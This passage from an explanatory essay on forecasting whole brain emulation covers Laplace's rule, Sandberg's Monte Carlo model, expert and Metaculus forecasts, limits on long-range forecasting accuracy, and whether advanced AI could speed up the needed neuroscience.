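| Neurons' behaviour worked out from their structure | Discovery | Tests on small animals, not yet done |
| Rules for how synapses change over hours and days | Discovery | Very little |
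| An explanation of consciousness, if anybody insists on one | Discovery | Nothing, until people agree on what would count |

Scaling and discovery aren't entirely separate, because scaling also needs new ideas. Somebody had to think of swelling brain tissue in a gel before microscopes could become so much cheaper to use. But a falling price usually results from many small inventions, and if one fails, another may replace it, so the average pace can stay fairly steady. A project that depends on a single missing idea has no such average to make its timing easier to forecast.

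An emulation also has to wait for its slowest step, and people tend to underestimate how much this delays it. Suppose three steps each have a 50 percent chance of being finished by 2050, and finishing one doesn't change the odds of finishing the others. The chance that all three are finished by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. So the median date for the emulation is well after 2050, even though the median for each step is 2050. If the steps tend to succeed together, the delay is smaller.

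### A forecast from almost no information

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule that can produce a date for a discovery from the length of the search alone. Suppose the discovery has the same unknown chance, p, of arriving in any given year. Suppose also that before the search began, every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of n failed years in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m failed years in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). If n years have already failed, the chance that the next m will fail too is therefore:

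(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

This equals one half when m is n + 1, so the median further wait is one year longer than the search has lasted so far.

The answer depends on when the search began, and nobody can say when that was for the brain. McCulloch and Pitts described their simplified neuron in 1943. Crick and Koch published their first theory of the neural basis of consciousness in 1990. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap in 2008. The table gives the number of years from each of these possible starting dates to 2026.

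| Search began | Failed years | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 83 | 2035 | 2110 | 2782 | 22% |
| 1990 | 36 | 2030 | 2063 | 2359 | 39% |
| 2008 | 18 | 2028 | 2045 | 2197 | 56% |

Three defensible starting points give medians as much as 65 years apart, and counting effort instead of years changes the median again. By the same reasoning, a forecaster should expect the discovery to take about as much further work as researchers have already done. If the total amount of work has been doubling every ten years and continues to, researchers will do that much again in the next ten, so the median is about 2036.

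The rule also assumes that the discovery is possible. Suppose a forecaster who started in 1990 thought there was a 10 percent chance that it wasn't. If the discovery is impossible, 36 failures were certain. If it is possible, Laplace's assumption gave them only a 1 in 37 chance. Her probability that it is impossible should now be:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/37) ≈ 80 percent

Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion, and the problem is the starting assumption. If every value of p is equally likely, the chance of success in the first year is 50 percent, so every later failure counts as a surprise, but no neuroscientist in 1990 thought the odds were that good.

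Laplace's rule is still of some use as a check. It gives a rough idea of what to believe about an unsolved problem before looking at the details, and its ranges are far wider than those experts usually offer. Anyone confident that we will understand how the brain works by 2035, or that we won't for two centuries, needs evidence that the rule leaves out.

### Sandberg's model

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to include that evidence. A Monte Carlo model repeatedly draws its uncertain inputs at random and calculates a result, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is. Sandberg ran his model 100,000 times. In each run, emulation becomes feasible once computers, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

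To estimate when computers will be ready, the model first randomly draws the level of detail that an emulation needs. The draws centre on detailed electrophysiology, the fifth level in Sandberg and Bostrom's list, and typically vary by one level up or down, which changes the computing required by a factor of 1,000 or more. The model then draws a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely, and a curve for the future price of computing. Sandberg made these curves by repeatedly sampling historical data at random and fitting an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to each sample. Computers are ready when the budget can buy the computing required.

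Sandberg counts the time needed for both scanning and neuroscience from the point when research moves from small samples to industrial scale, which he places sometime in the 30 years after 2014. He regards scanning as engineering and expects it to take about ten years from then, with a standard deviation of ten years. He gives neuroscience a much wider standard deviation of 30 years, because he sees no way to estimate how long it will take.

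The two runs below use made-up draws to show how the parts combine.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Computers ready | 2055 | 2034 |
| Large-scale research starts | 2028 | 2040 |
| Scanning ready | 2038 | 2046 |
| Neuroscience ready | 2049 | 2081 |
| Emulation feasible | 2055 | 2081 |

Across all his runs, Sandberg found a median date of 2064 for emulation, if it ever arrives. A quarter of the successful runs finished by 2053 and three quarters by 2080. 2.4 percent finished before 2040. Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

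The cause of the delay affects how much warning people would get. In a run like A, researchers would emulate small animals years earlier, then wait for computers large enough for a human. In a run like B, computers would have been powerful enough for 47 years before researchers found the missing idea. The field might have looked stuck for decades, and then its first successful emulation could be cheap enough to run in huge numbers.

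### What moves the median

Sandberg's median date of 2064 counts only the runs in which emulation arrives. In 20 percent of all runs, computing became permanently too expensive before it was good enough. If those runs count as "never", the date with even odds is later, probably in the early 2070s. With an older set of data on computing prices, the median for successful runs was 2059, only five years earlier. But 51 percent of all runs with that data never succeeded, so emulation was slightly less likely than not in that version.

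The economist Robin Hanson responded to an earlier version of the model in *Computing cost floor soon*, on Overcoming Bias, and objected to the assumption behind these failures. The curves imply that the cost of computing will barely fall after about 2040, while the money available to a project never grows. Hanson called this "crazy implausible". He could accept that progress will slow, but not that brains grown in wombs will remain a cheaper way to compute than anything a factory could make.

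Hanson's objection is reasonable, but removing the floor doesn't make the predicted date earlier. When Sandberg tried a plain exponential curve, which never levels off, and left every assumption about the brain unchanged, the median date rose by 51 years to 2115. An exponential fits the whole history of computing with a single growth rate, so it misses the faster improvement of recent years and predicts slower progress in the coming decades.

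The historical data do little to restrict the S-shaped curves. By 2100, the curves' 90 percent range for the computing power a dollar buys covers 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, a dollar would buy about 3 × 10⁵² instructions a second, roughly 300 times a physical limit that Sandberg quotes for a kilogram of matter. Such extremes have little effect on the median.

The neuroscience part of the model isn't based on any data. Sandberg explains that scientists can't tell how long an open-ended problem will take until they know what sort of problem it is, and by then comparing it with similar problems is too late to help. He also assumes that the problem has a solution. If 30 years is the wrong spread, nothing in the model would show it. The model also doesn't account for better scanning speeding up neuroscience, an omission Sandberg lists among the things to improve. It ignores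 the cost of energy too, although in some runs a single emulation would need more than the world's entire electricity production.

Sandberg describes the model as largely a combination of his own guesses and recommends treating its predictions very cautiously. It is useful mainly for comparing assumptions. For instance, people who disagree about the date may find that they actually disagree about computer prices, which they could study, rather than about the brain.

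### Forecasts that have not yet come due

Several other forecasts are still open. The oldest is William Bainbridge's survey, published in 2005 according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*. He asked 26 contributors to government-backed reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, few of whom worked on AI. The forecasting website Metaculus has a running question that 173 people had answered by November 2025. Maximilian Schons gave his own estimate in the Asimov Press essay that accompanied the 2025 report. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post, quotes it at length. The Allen Institute published its article on the subject in May 2026.

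| Source | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge's survey, 2005 | The computing power and knowledge exist to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" | Median 2085 |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Emulation becomes feasible, if it ever does | Median 2064 |
| Schons, 2025 | First human emulation, on an optimistic view and if emulations of small brains succeed | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
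| Metaculus, November 2025 | Somebody first emulates a human brain in full | March 2073 (December 2041 to 2204) |
| Allen Institute, May 2026 | Scientists emulate a human brain | "A few decades" |

Most of these dates fall in the second half of this century, but they answer such different questions that one date hardly supports or undermines another. Bainbridge asked about any machine equivalent to a brain, so an AI system not based on biological neurons might qualify. He also asked when people could build one, and Sandberg's date is likewise for feasibility. Metaculus asks when somebody will actually do it, which also requires someone to have a reason and the money.

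Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for emulating a human brain, and only if researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons. Meeting that condition would involve most of the discovery steps. If somebody thought there was a 50 percent chance of meeting it in time, and a 50 percent chance that a human emulation would then follow in the late 2040s, the overall chance would be 25 percent. Schons also warns that the human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

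On Metaculus, the range in brackets normally contains the middle half of the combined forecast. Here it runs from 31 years before the median to 131 years after it, so the month in "March 2073" is meaningless and the users are much less sure that emulation will come by 2150 than that date suggests. In a separate question, 41 users predicted the cost of an hour of the first emulation's experience. Their median was $7,620, with a range from $138 to $381,000.

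The Allen Institute's article gives the vaguest date for a human brain, but it also includes a forecast that people can check soon. Scientists estimate that they could fully emulate the brains of a zebrafish and a fruit fly between 2029 and 2034. If they succeed, they will have met Schons's condition. If the models still need hand adjustment to match a living fly after 2034, the dates forecast for a human brain should be pushed later by more than the few years lost, because the method will be in doubt.

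None of these forecasts is about consciousness. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios*, wrote a survey for experts that covers it. They define a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, whether a trained AI or a brain simulation, so an emulation without that capacity would not count, however well it worked. They consider only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed.

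Their questionnaire is better designed than most. They asked separately how likely digital minds are to be possible in principle, how likely anyone is ever to create one, and how likely the first is to exist by 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2100. Respondents who doubt the whole idea can therefore say so instead of choosing a distant year. They also asked which type will come first, so that a date for conscious AI isn't mistaken for a date for a simulated brain. A survey on brain emulation that used this format would be more informative than any now available.

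### How accuracy falls with distance

Very few people have checked forecasts made 40 or 50 years ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics, found that their accuracy fell almost to chance at about five years ahead. In 2023, he and his colleagues published a study of longer forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997. Experts had estimated how likely it was that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers had chosen slow-changing topics to give the experts a fair chance.

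Specialists beat well-informed generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster for border changes as forecasts looked further ahead. One plausible explanation is that a country needs years to build reactors and enrichment plants, and experts can watch the construction, whereas a state can break up within months. Scaling steps are more like a weapons programme, because outsiders can follow the number of microscopes and the price of a traced neuron. Discovery steps may be more like border changes. This is only an analogy, and even these long forecasts covered half the time between now and 2073.

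The lack of feedback is a problem for forecasts of AI too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, points out that the field has no resolved forecasts against which to measure anybody's calibration. Somebody who predicts emulation for 2073 may never find out whether she is overconfident, while somebody who predicts next week's rain finds out quickly.

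### Why a rough number may still be useful

People who have to make decisions can't avoid the question by refusing to name a date. A research council that spends nothing on mapping brains, for example, is acting as though emulation were remote or worthless. If it writes down a probability, others can at least challenge it.

A forecast with a wide range can still rule out some dates. In 2014, while Markram was still promising a simulated human brain within about a decade, Sandberg's model gave emulation only a tiny chance of arriving before 2030. The model's inputs were mostly guesses, and most neuroscientists would have said the same without it. Still, the European Commission would have done better to rely on the model than on the proposal it had funded.

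Sarma and colleagues defend forecasts differently, comparing them to the scenarios that military planners prepare for without agreeing on how likely each one is. On this view, officials should ask what they would do in a range of futures and decide in advance which events would make them think again. For emulation, obvious examples are a fly model that passes a withheld perturbation test and a complete mouse connectome.

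This defence works for preparations that take little effort or are useful anyway, such as rules for how to treat an emulated animal. It is weaker when a decision depends on the date itself. Somebody who pays to have their brain preserved, in the hope that engineers will emulate it, needs to know whether the organisation storing it must last 40 years or 400, and they can't work that out from a median of 2073 with a range to 2204.

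### If AI does the neuroscience

All the forecasts above might be too late if AI systems learn to do research better than people. The 2026 LessWrong post considers what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived tomorrow, and concludes that emulation could follow several years later, but probably not within several months. Its author used an AI model for much of the writing and many of the calculations.

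The post estimates how long the steps that even a very intelligent machine could not speed up would take. AI could take over tracing and proofreading almost completely, and design better experiments, but a person or robot would still have to grow cells, preserve tissue, slice it, stain it and photograph it.

| Step | Time | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1 to 3 months to mature, and researchers need 2 to 4 batches |
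| Test the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Each scan takes weeks, and each mistake means another scan |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The steps mostly have to happen in this order, because there is nothing to test on a mouse until the rules exist. Together they take 7 to 20 months. Skipping the mouse test would be reckless, because scanning destroys the brain and researchers could not go back for anything they had missed.

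With the best combination of current methods, scanning a human brain in a year would need about 16,000 microscopes, and scanning it in three months would need about 64,000. The microscopes are fairly simple, but nobody makes them on that scale.

The lower limit is convincing because it depends on chemistry and cell growth. The suggestion that emulation might take only a year or a few years is much less convincing, because it assumes that the necessary discoveries will follow once there are enough data. The post itself acknowledges the weakness of this assumption. A model with fixed synapses may behave realistically for seconds or minutes, but simulating anything longer requires knowing the rules by which synapses change over hours and days.

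Those rules are hard to measure because the methods that show a synapse in enough detail also destroy it, so researchers can look at each synapse only once. They could grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, and preserve different samples at different moments. The post estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation would need, or whether neurons in a dish follow the same rules as neurons in a brain.

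Mistakes in these rules might not be obvious. Antidepressants, sleeping pills and lack of sleep all affect how people learn or feel without making them incoherent. The post suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might behave as the original would on a long course of drugs, recognisable but with a different personality. To detect such a change, researchers would have to watch the emulation for a long time and compare it with living animals, which learn only at their natural speed.

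Schons doubts that AI would shorten the schedule much. He expects extraordinary speedups in some tasks, but sees dozens of steps that depend on one another and can't go faster than the biology allows. A 20-year research programme might, for example, spend 12 years on thinking, programming and analysis and 8 on waiting for tissue, animals and machines. An AI that did the first part ten times as fast would cut the 12 years to 1.2, but the programme would still take 9.2 years, and no further speedup in that part could bring it below 8.

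The calculation treats the 8 years as fixed, but a good scientist can often find one experiment that makes three others unnecessary, and an AI might be much better at this than people. It could also replace some laboratory work with simulations of single synapses, although according to the post each simulated measurement would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

### The forecasts for AI disagree too

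If emulation follows advanced AI within a few years, its date depends mainly on when such AI arrives, and forecasters disagree about that by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey taken in April and May of that year. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: a system that outperforms 90 percent of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

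The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the survey's panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median forecast of 2047.

The headline year of 2050 leaves out the other 20 percent. Multiplying the experts' figures gives a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because the experts' median answers don't represent one person's consistent beliefs.

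Other methods produce much earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets, and models based on trends in computing, put AGI in the 2030s. Forecasts linked to particular abilities, including those on Metaculus, have moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. By contrast, the latest large survey of AI researchers in the RAND report has a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The median for the full automation of labour, a similar-sounding question, is 69 years later, in 2116.

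Forecasters who expect slower AI progress may be underestimating it. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This is one measure of one skill, and it is weak evidence about progress in neuroscience.

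Metaculus users seem to expect AGI around 2030 and a human brain emulation in 2073, a gap of more than 40 years. The LessWrong post allows for a gap of only a few years. Some of the difference may come from old forecasts that nobody has updated. Some users may also share Schons's doubts, or think the missing discoveries are harder to make than the post suggests.

Emulation might also become feasible without anyone choosing to do it. According to the post, an emulation would cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, which is tens to hundreds of times more than hiring a person for the same mental work, and AI systems would cost even less than a person. Anyone with the technology to emulate a brain would therefore have little commercial reason to use it. The remaining customers would be medical researchers and people who want to survive as emulations, so forecasting the first emulation of a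 human brain partly requires forecasting how much they will be willing to pay.
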